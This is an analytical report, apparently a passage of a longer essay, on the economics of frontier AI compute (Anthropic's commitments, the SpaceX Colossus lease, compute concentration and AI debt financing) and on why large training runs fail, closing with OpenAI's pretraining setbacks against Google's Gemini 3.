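Anthropic can pay its bills in the short term. Even with no customers, its cash reserve and the money from its share sale would cover about three years of bills at $70.7 billion a year. But its existing commitments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. For compute to stay at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach about $200 billion, compared with a run rate of $81 billion in late November. Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic will need more compute than it has ordered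 so far.

Customers have committed to far less. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. These contracts pass some of the risk to customers, but the $13.8 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September was only about a fifth of the following year's compute bill.

### The price of buying late

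Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, according to a passage of the amended prospectus quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic didn't publish the difference, but second-quarter costs allow a rough estimate. If compute had cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did in the second quarter, the third-quarter bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If short-term prices caused all of that $1.7 billion difference, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for capacity that would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term rates, a premium of about 50%.

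The true premium could be higher, because Anthropic also became more efficient during the quarter. It could also be lower, if Anthropic used more of the new chips for research. On the same assumptions, each dollar of short-term compute still supported about $1.40 of revenue. Anthropic was probably better off buying late than turning customers away, though ordering the capacity earlier would have been better still.

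### xAI built first and then found a tenant

xAI chose to own its data centres. It built Colossus 1 and 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, in record time, and by the end of 2025 they held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s. But its Grok models did not attract enough customers to use them. SpaceX's AI division spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.3 billion, according to techyes' *SpaceX Anthropic IPO AI capacity deal Colossus* (2026).

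In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI puts at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equalled about a quarter of the compute Anthropic had in December 2025. SpaceX began handing over capacity in May, whereas a new data centre would have taken years to build.

SpaceX published the terms that month in its own prospectus. The total came to almost $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies had agreed a much larger deal by October. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two versions:

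| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn, from December |
| Total price | $44bn–46bn | up to $120.5bn |
| Term | to May 2029 | into 2029 |
| Either side can first give notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The June terms covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so Anthropic was paying roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. Epoch AI thinks this price may have included a large premium.

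SpaceX seems to have done well from the lease, though not as well as Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* suggests. It says SpaceX built the first two clusters in Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt and could recoup its investment in under a month. A complete AI data centre costs $38 million to $50 million per megawatt, so the lower figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. SpaceX's capital spending on AI from the start of 2025 to March 2026 was $20.4 billion. The original rent would have taken about 16 months to cover that, before running costs, which is still quick for capacity that xAI could not fill.

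xAI's mistake was cheap because its rival was short of chips. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It was arguing at the time that its business did not depend on Anthropic, so it had a reason to sound confident. By the third quarter, a single customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

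According to Elon Musk, SpaceX proposed the short notice period. It allows SpaceX to take the chips back if Grok improves or another tenant offers more. SpaceX said in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity there. Anthropic therefore gets a large part of its compute from a competitor that could give notice as early as January 2027.

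### Whether buying shuts rivals out

A developer that bought enough of the world's compute could, in principle, prevent rivals from training or serving competitive models. At the end of 2025, no developer was close to doing this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. It thinks the five largest frontier developers combined probably used less than half of it.

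These shares are uncertain partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were running. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and Epoch AI's later median estimates for the five developers add up to 38% of that. If they take six months, about 12 million were running, and the five had roughly half.

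The rest of the compute has many uses. Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and other companies run open-weight models or make images and video. A frontier developer with enough money could outbid many of these users for their compute.

Outbidding other buyers for compute raises prices. The cost of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. That rise means a developer with a fixed budget can rent about 23% less compute. Older chips, which a small developer might have hoped to rent cheaply, also became more expensive. Second Thoughts notes that rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling but then began to rise sharply. Developers with long contracts at agreed prices don't pay more until they need extra capacity, so a shortage favours those that ordered early.

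Epoch AI also considers what would happen if the two leaders kept growing faster than the rest of the industry. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, reaching 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five (Epoch AI rounds the latter to about 80%).

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. In the sixth year the two companies would have an impossible 112% of the world's compute, so before then they would have to slow down or the world would have to produce chips much faster. For the companies to keep quadrupling their compute once they used most of the supply, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. OpenAI's plans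 already imply a slight slowdown, from tripling its electrical capacity each year to multiplying it by about 2.5.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is better evidence than the illustration. OpenAI had ordered early, and the analyst Dylan Patel warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute as OpenAI reserved the best supply. Anthropic did run short and paid more for the capacity it bought late. It still overtook OpenAI in revenue that spring and signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts within eleven months. OpenAI's early orders made Anthropic's compute more expensive but did not keep it out of the market.

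Suppliers had good reasons to sell to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company with one big tenant has a weak position in renewal negotiations and could be left with empty buildings if the tenant fails. Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest large backer, rents about a gigawatt of computing capacity to Anthropic. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, signed a contract with OpenAI in February 2026. Google rents chips to OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, even though it needs its own chips for Gemini.

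But these suppliers were choosing among customers that could sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. A new developer without large revenue or rich investors would have less to offer and would face the higher rental prices. Large orders seem more likely to keep newcomers out than to let one leader exclude the other.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some suppliers help pay for the orders they receive. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that $5 billion of the new investment was due immediately and the rest depended on milestones. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon also gave Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Google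 has committed $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Armbruster's blog post *Anthropic S1 IPO enterprise contract lock in 2026* (2026), which is a weaker source than a company filing.

Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, which spends all of it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gets its cash back as revenue, and Anthropic has in effect traded shares for compute. Both companies gain if Anthropic uses the compute to win paying customers. Otherwise, Amazon has supplied $5 billion of compute for shares that may be worth little, although its cloud sales looked strong in the meantime.

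Such deals have helped a follower catch up. Anthropic could order compute that its revenue could not yet pay for, and Amazon gained a large customer for its own chips. But suppliers give this money to developers they already expect to succeed.

### Borrowing costs and the Bank of England's warning

Much of the remaining money is debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, would cover part of the lenders' losses if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease. The structure was meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, but the lenders would still depend mainly on Anthropic's rent. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

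If a builder borrows the full $50 billion for a gigawatt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $500 million a year. The builder may pass that cost on to the tenant through higher rent, or abandon the project.

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned about this borrowing in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as the year before and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

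The Bank also estimated these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). It is not a forecast of losses. The Bank was concerned about how the companies' finances are connected, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). If one large developer could not pay, its cloud suppliers could lose rent and the value of their shares in it at the same time, and their lenders could then become less willing to finance data centres for everyone else.

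Smaller cloud companies would probably be the first to have trouble borrowing. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that it might receive their capacity late or not at all if that financing ran out. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building.

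In late October, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. SpaceX stood to benefit if that was true, because it competes with those companies for tenants. If he was right, Anthropic would find it harder to replace Colossus with cheaper long-term capacity, and SpaceX could seek a higher rent by threatening to give 90 days' notice.

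## How a large training run fails, and what the failure costs

A developer that has secured its chips can still waste months of computing time. The most expensive failure can be a run that finishes on schedule but produces a disappointing model, because the developer may not notice the problem until late. Engineers describe causes such as broken hardware, accumulated arithmetic errors, training that lets a model see the text it should be predicting, and new methods that work only in small tests. Developers rarely explain their failures in public, so much of what outsiders know about particular models is rumour.

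### Broken chips and saved progress

In most large runs, each chip works on its share of the data for a few seconds, then all the chips combine their results and begin the next step together. If one chip fails, the rest have to wait. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of work on 24,000 of Meta's chips and reports that one faulty component can leave thousands of them idle.

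Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* takes its failure rate from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 failures. That is about one failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time, so a single chip would run for almost six years before failing. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a run on a million chips would have one every three minutes.

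Developers protect themselves by saving checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to resume training. After a failure, the developer replaces the chip, loads the last checkpoint and redoes the work since then. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means redoing more work. Epoch AI writes the share of time lost as

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

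where t is the time between checkpoints, c is the time it takes to save one, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate per chip. The term c/t is the time spent saving. Failures arrive at the rate gλ, and each one destroys half an interval of work on average, which gives the other term. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ). Llama 3.1 needed about 2.5 seconds per checkpoint, so the best interval was about four minutes and the loss about 2.1%. With 100,000 chips and the same saving time, the best interval would be about 95 seconds and the loss about 5%.

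This formula leaves out restart time, which was the bigger problem for Meta. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run at that scale fails every 18 minutes and takes up to ten minutes to restart. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. A ten-minute restart left eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. At that rate, a 90-day run would complete 40 days of work.

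Meta's engineers solved most of this by dividing the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops. The repaired group copies the current parameters from the others and rejoins. This reduced the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. The engineers measured the stall on 98,000 chips but checked the effect on the model's quality with only 256, so the effect on quality at full scale is an extrapolation. In a separate stress test of a similar method, PyTorch, an open-source project whose software many developers use for training, kept a run going through 1,200 failures without checkpoints.

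Epoch AI suggests saving each chip's checkpoint to the memory of several other chips, which takes about a third of a second. A cluster would then need about 560 million chips before failures came as quickly as checkpoints could be saved. Google DeepMind has described a similar method for Gemini. Epoch AI is probably right that hardware failures won't prevent larger training runs, but Meta's figures suggest that a developer without this kind of engineering could lose more than half its compute at 100,000 chips.

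A chip that produces wrong results is harder to deal with than one that stops. Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from numerical errors on a job with about 32,000 chips. Engineers traced the errors to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Its size matches that of Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced but never released. Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters and trained on 32,000 chips, according to Glenn Lockwood's *Llama 4*. If this job was training Behemoth, broken hardware wasted a few percent of its time, and something else made the model weak.

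### Sums that lose small numbers

Chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. Half precision, which uses 16 bits per number, can hold every whole number up to 2,048. From there to 4,096 it can hold only every second one, and above that the gaps keep growing.

Suppose a program starts at zero and adds 10,000 ones, one at a time, in half precision. The total is correct until it reaches 2,048. The next sum should be 2,049, but half precision cannot represent that number. It lies exactly between 2,048 and 2,050, and under the standard rounding rule it is rounded to 2,048. The same thing happens at every later step, so the program finishes with 2,048 instead of 10,000.

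A bug like this is said to have slowed the training of GPT-4. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats the story in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, but doesn't name the person who told him. After each step, the chips add up their gradients, the small adjustments to each parameter that each chip calculates from its share of the data. OpenAI was supposedly doing these sums in half precision, so small gradients vanished when they were added to a large total. In Patel's example, the total sticks at 1,024 and is about ten times too small. It should stick at 2,048 and be 4.9 times too small, but the mechanism is the same. His flashcards, *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, list this among the "rumored" causes of failed runs.

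The bug is easy to miss because small tests don't trigger it. For example, adding 1,000 ones in half precision gives exactly 1,000. Once found, the bug is easy to fix. Keeping the running total in 32 bits gives exact whole numbers up to about 16.8 million, and adding the numbers in pairs also avoids most of the rounding error.

OpenAI's staff have spoken publicly about a summing bug in a later model, GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on their talk, quotes them as saying the fault was in a simple summation in PyTorch, on a code path that few programs used. When the team voted on the likely cause, this one got the fewest votes. Fixing it cleared up several problems that had seemed unrelated. This makes the GPT-4 story easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm it.

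A contact of Dwarkesh Patel's considered bias much worse than random error. Ten thousand rounding errors of size one typically add up to about 100 if each is as likely to go up as down, but to 10,000 if they all go the same way.

### Letting the model see the answer

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In most of their layers, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts, so the model can have a huge number of parameters but use only some of them for each token. If most tokens go to the same experts, the others learn little and the chips running them sit idle.

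The usual method, token choice, sends each token to the experts that score highest for it, and the developer adds a correction to spread the load. Expert choice instead gives each expert the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, so every expert gets an equal share.

A language model is supposed to predict each token from earlier text alone. Suppose an expert can process only two tokens from the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and selects place names first. At "is", the model has to predict "Paris". If the expert selects "France" and "Paris", it leaves out "is", and the model can learn that being left out by this expert means a place name is coming. When someone uses the finished model, "Paris" hasn't been generated yet, so that clue isn't available.

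Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information can leak this way. If each token uses an average of K experts, a fraction R of the total, the leak can exceed K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token in each layer. With two experts out of 16, that is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers, compared with the 15 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

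The same researchers, some of them at DeepSeek, looked for the leak in a model with 2 billion parameters. When experts chose from just 512 tokens at a time, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, fell abnormally, by about 10%. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the tokens so that a word no longer competed with the words that followed it. They called such leakage "fatal" because it ruins the model's ability to generalise and makes its scores unreliable.

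Expert choice is one of the rumoured reasons why Llama 4 disappointed. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in the SemiAnalysis report *Meta Superintelligence*, believe it was one of four main causes of Behemoth's failure, along with chunked attention (a way of saving memory), poor data and badly coordinated experiments. They write that Meta switched Behemoth to token choice partway through the run, which left it clearly worse than a model trained with token choice throughout.

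The rumour fits Behemoth better than the models Meta released. Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to one routed expert, according to Cameron Wolfe's *Llama 4*, so it seems to use token choice. But SemiAnalysis says Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth, and distillation could have passed on some of the larger model's weaknesses.

Expert choice looks less damaging in newer experiments. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) let experts choose from pools of different sizes, then tested the models without access to later text.

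| Method | Tokens in the pool | Loss on new text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice, with a load correction | not applicable | 2.892 |
| Expert choice | 2,000 | 2.910 |
| Expert choice | 8,000 | 2.845 |
| Expert choice | 512,000 | 2.843 |

In a large pool, one later token has almost no influence on whether an earlier one gets a place. With a pool that large, expert choice beat token choice, as long as the finished model used a fixed score threshold for each expert. SemiAnalysis gives 128,000 tokens as an example of a training pool's size. If Meta's pool was anything like that, the leak was probably small, and the mid-run switch or the other three problems did more harm. But the largest model that Sun and colleagues trained was about a thousandth of Behemoth's size, so this isn't conclusive.

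Token dropping can leak later text too. Each expert has room for a limited number of tokens, and when too many arrive, the program drops the ones with the lowest scores. A later token with a higher score can push out an earlier one, so what happens to the earlier token depends on text that comes after it. Dwarkesh Patel heard that this was a problem for Google's Gemini 2 Pro, but that is also a rumour, with no measurements to support it. He admits he doesn't fully understand why such a small departure from normal use should matter so much. It may be partly because a leak makes the training loss look better than it should, which misleads the engineers and distorts what the model learns.

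### Methods that work only in small tests

A compute multiplier is a change in method that gives the same capability for less compute. One that works in a small experiment may fail in a run thousands of times larger.

*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes such a case at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Foreman's team compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters. In a 1,000-step test on a model with 2 billion parameters, an optimiser called Muon had the lowest loss, 3.557, and SophiaG had the highest, 4.719. In real runs of the same model, with 128 times as much data in each step, Muon broke down after about 1.1 trillion tokens and SophiaG reached the lowest loss. The full run was 4.67 trillion tokens, so a test long enough to reveal the fault would have used almost a quarter of the run's compute.

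The team then tried a model with 80 billion parameters, and three optimisers failed within 14 steps. The one that had seemed safest in a preliminary test failed first. Foreman blames limited numerical precision at that model size, not his team's settings.

SemiAnalysis describes similar trouble at Meta, which trained Behemoth with some design choices it hadn't properly tested. One was chunked attention, which divides a long text into blocks. In most layers, a token at the start of a block has no access to the previous block. This saves memory but makes it harder for the model to follow a chain of reasoning longer than a block. SemiAnalysis thinks Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed the problem. Meta also switched mid-run to data from its own web crawler, then struggled to clean it and remove duplicates because it had never tried the process at that scale.

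Developers usually add several multipliers at once. Ten improvements of 10% each multiply to a gain of 2.6 times, but if each has a 5% chance of hiding a fault that appears only at scale, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does. Using only five would lower the risk to 23% and the gain to 1.6 times. The 5% is an invented figure, but developers do face this trade-off, and the schedule of training runs makes it harder. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* points out that developers do only a few big pretraining runs a year. An improvement that misses one has to wait for the next, so researchers have a reason to include it before it's ready.

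Even the tests can mislead. According to Patel and colleagues, OpenAI judged experiments for GPT-4.5 partly by how well models predicted its private code, and discovered mid-run that some of that code was copied from public sources and that the model had memorised it.

### Why a fault can stay hidden for weeks

Some errors build up so slowly that a test of 100 billion tokens would miss them. *Apertus* (2025) reports that engineers training the open model of that name switched to 8-bit numbers after about 8 trillion tokens. Training became 26% faster, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. The loss then stayed stable for another 300 billion tokens before rising substantially, so the engineers went back to the old format. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites a similar experiment in which 8-bit training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model began to go wrong only after 200 billion tokens.

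Other faults make a model worse without making the run look broken. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, mentions a bug in how the company split a model across chips. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that chips holding different parts of the model all started from the same random seed, when each should have had its own. The model kept learning, but less well than it should have. The team found the cause after 1 trillion tokens of training and had to restart the run.

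Engineers also see a lot of false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said that signs of trouble turned out to be harmless about half the time, according to a transcript quoted in Glenn Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. The team also described a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss". Stopping 100,000 chips to investigate costs $200,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, so engineers always have a reason to wait another day.

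### Whether experience removes the faults

Developers have become much better at dealing with familiar problems. Meta's OPT-175B, one of the past runs on Foreman's list, needed 35 manual restarts in two months on about 1,000 chips. Llama 3 used 16 times as many chips, and its software recovered from 99% of failures automatically. OpenAI's engineers said failure rates are high when a new generation of hardware arrives and drop significantly later in the run.

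But new problems keep replacing the old ones. Faulty processors used to be the main cause of interruptions at Meta. After engineers reduced these faults to the fourth most common cause, memory faults became the most common, and connection devices that had caused almost no trouble accounted for 18% of interruptions. New kinds of training also fail in new ways. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), 8-bit reinforcement learning typically went wrong after about 100 steps, and many of the models' answers turned into nonsense.

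Dwarkesh Patel's contact expected each new scale to bring new faults, and these cases mostly support that view. With experience, training at last year's scale becomes routine, but the developer with the largest run still meets new problems first. Its rivals may learn about them for free. Wang and colleagues published their warning about expert choice in August 2024, eight months before Meta released the first Llama 4 models.

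### The price of one failure

A 90-day run on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $4.8 million a day, or $432 million in total. If engineers found a fault on day 60 that began soon after day 20, and restarted from the day-20 checkpoint, they would lose 40 days of work that cost $192 million. The run would then finish on day 130.

The loss is greater if the fault was there from the beginning, as in Hugging Face's case, and the engineers need a month to find the cause. Then all 60 days of training are lost and the run finishes on day 180, three months late. If the chips do nothing useful during the search, the failure costs as much as the whole run should have.

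| | Restart from day 20 | Restart from the beginning after a month's search |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on lost work | $192m | $288m |
| Compute idle during the search | none | up to $144m |
| Run finishes | day 130 | day 180 |
| Growth in the length of task leading models can do during the delay | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Lost profit, at $10m a day for four months | $400m | $900m |

The compute costs would be more than two and a half times as high at the roughly $5.30 an hour that Anthropic first agreed to pay for SpaceX's chips.

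A developer with long-term contracts pays for its chips whether or not the run works, so the $192 million may not be an extra expense. The developer does lose the other work those chips could have done. Forty days on 100,000 chips is 96 million chip-hours, enough for about 570 week-long experiments on 1,000 chips each. The lost experiments and the $192 million are two measures of the same loss, so they shouldn't be added together.

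The developer also loses time. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of software tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model that would have matched the best on its planned release date but comes out three months late would face rivals that can do tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)).

One benefit of starting again is that the developer can use what it has learned in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, or about 1.3 times in three months. A developer that resumes from a checkpoint can use fewer of these improvements, since much of the model's design is already fixed. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to argue that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a run that started later with better chips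 and methods would overtake them. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which increases the time a hidden fault can waste, and they could reach that limit around 2027.

Lost sales could be the largest cost of a failed run. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He was writing about US government limits on releases, but a failed run also cuts into those months. Suppose a new model would add $10 million a day to profit for four months, until rivals match it. If it is released 40 days late and the rivals are on time, the developer loses $400 million in profit, about twice what it lost in compute.

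Whether $10 million a day is realistic depends on the developer. It is about 7% of daily revenue for a company with a run rate of $50 billion. A small developer could never earn that much from one model, so wasted compute would be its larger loss. The older model also keeps earning some money, and more post-training can improve it while the developer repairs the run.

### Who can afford to fail

The $192 million is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and 61% of everything MiniMax spent in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax would plan a smaller run, but if that run took most of its budget, there might be no money for another.

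A rich developer can also start several attempts at once. If each has a 30% chance of failing and the causes are unrelated, two attempts both fail 9% of the time and three all fail 2.7% of the time. In practice, attempts at the same company share code, data and chips, so one fault can ruin them all. If shared faults account for 10 percentage points of the 30% and the other causes are unrelated, two attempts both fail about 14% of the time. That is about half the risk of a single attempt, at twice the compute cost.

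Richer developers can also afford large trial runs. OpenAI's staff said they did "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5. A poorer developer has to rely more on small tests, which are the most likely to miss a fault like Muon's. It can reduce the risk by copying methods that others have already used at its scale, but this gives it less chance of finding a better method first.

Interconnects advises developers to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them, which is easier for a developer that can afford another run. Meta could afford one. But if SemiAnalysis is right that Behemoth suffered from untested choices and a lack of leadership to decide between competing ideas, a second run by the same team could easily have failed too.

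## OpenAI's pretraining trouble and Google's return to the front

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and then, by most outside accounts, did not put another fully new pretrained model into wide use for almost two years. In between, it trained a much bigger model, GPT-4.5, which cost too much to run for what it could do. Google took the lead in November 2025. OpenAI's trouble is the best-documented case of a leading developer's large training runs going wrong, although much of the evidence comes from leaked memos and analysts' reports.

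| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, trained on less compute than GPT-4.5 |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3; reports appear of an OpenAI repair project, Shallotpeat |
| 1 December 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declares a "code red"; reports follow of another project, Garlic |
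| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 5 August 2026 | Google replaces the leaders of Google DeepMind |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 September 2026 | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra; Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

### A bigger model that cost too much

OpenAI's staff say that each whole number in a GPT name stands for about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-4.5 was half a step, or about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team trained it across several. In the transcript that Lockwood quotes, the run's status tracker at one point showed a finish about two years away, and the team brought the date much closer by fixing problems during the run.

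AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimates that GPT-4.5 was about five times the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged customers far more for it:

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens of input | $75 | $5 |
| Price per million tokens of output | $150 | $15 |
| Cost of a request with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | 90 cents | 6.5 cents |

GPT-4.5's developers thought it had more common sense and a better feel for nuance, but customers were starting to pay for coding. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" for the company.

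### Better models from an old base

By then OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its products. In September 2024 it introduced o1, the first of its reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, the pretrained model from which post-training starts. If so, post-training alone improved OpenAI's flagship models for 18 months.

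Scaling up post-training instead of pretraining could save a lot of money, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining.

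Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the same example, $22 million would buy what had cost $202 million. Both comparisons are illustrations based on limited data and leave out experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning takes huge numbers of attempts, and a bigger model makes each one slower and more expensive. OpenAI probably also lacked enough good training tasks, and it was in a hurry because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding. Epoch AI thinks it therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The resulting model, GPT-5, was among the best available at release. It was probably the first GPT to use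 less training compute than the one before.

### Gemini 3 and the code red

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025. The Information reported that the model's biggest gains came from pretraining, where OpenAI had recently struggled. Many researchers think better pretraining helps a model handle subjects outside its training data, so OpenAI couldn't count on more post-training to catch up.

Altman told staff in a memo that Google had been doing excellent work, especially in pretraining. He expected "temporary economic headwinds" and some "rough" vibes, according to the news site The Decoder. On 1 December he declared the code red, which moved resources into improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including OpenAI's advertising plans. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

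Three days before Altman's code red, SemiAnalysis published the most often repeated claim about OpenAI's pretraining trouble. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that, since releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's top researchers had not finished any full-scale pretraining run that both succeeded and produced a widely deployed frontier model.

OpenAI finished GPT-4.5 after GPT-4o and sold it, so it is wrong to shorten SemiAnalysis's claim, as people sometimes do, to "OpenAI hasn't finished a pretraining run since GPT-4o". GPT-4.5 doesn't contradict the full claim, because OpenAI never deployed it broadly and whether it was successful is debatable. OpenAI may also have completed smaller runs, or large ones that it kept for internal use. SemiAnalysis did not say how it knew, and OpenAI does not publish which base model each product uses.

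### Shallotpeat, Garlic and Spud

Altman's memo mentioned a model named Shallotpeat that OpenAI was already developing. A person familiar with the model said it was meant to fix bugs that had appeared in pretraining. The Decoder guesses that the name is a joke about bad soil, because shallots grow poorly in peat.

In early December, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told colleagues that another model, codenamed Garlic, was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on coding and reasoning. The Information expected it to be released as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 by early 2026.

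In Core Memory's podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), published on the day of the code red, Chen said OpenAI had spent the last half year "supercharging" its pretraining and had built a new team for it. He thought OpenAI could now go "head-to-head with Gemini 3" on pretraining. Chen had reason to sound confident, since rivals were trying to recruit his staff. But Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis also wrote in January that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems.

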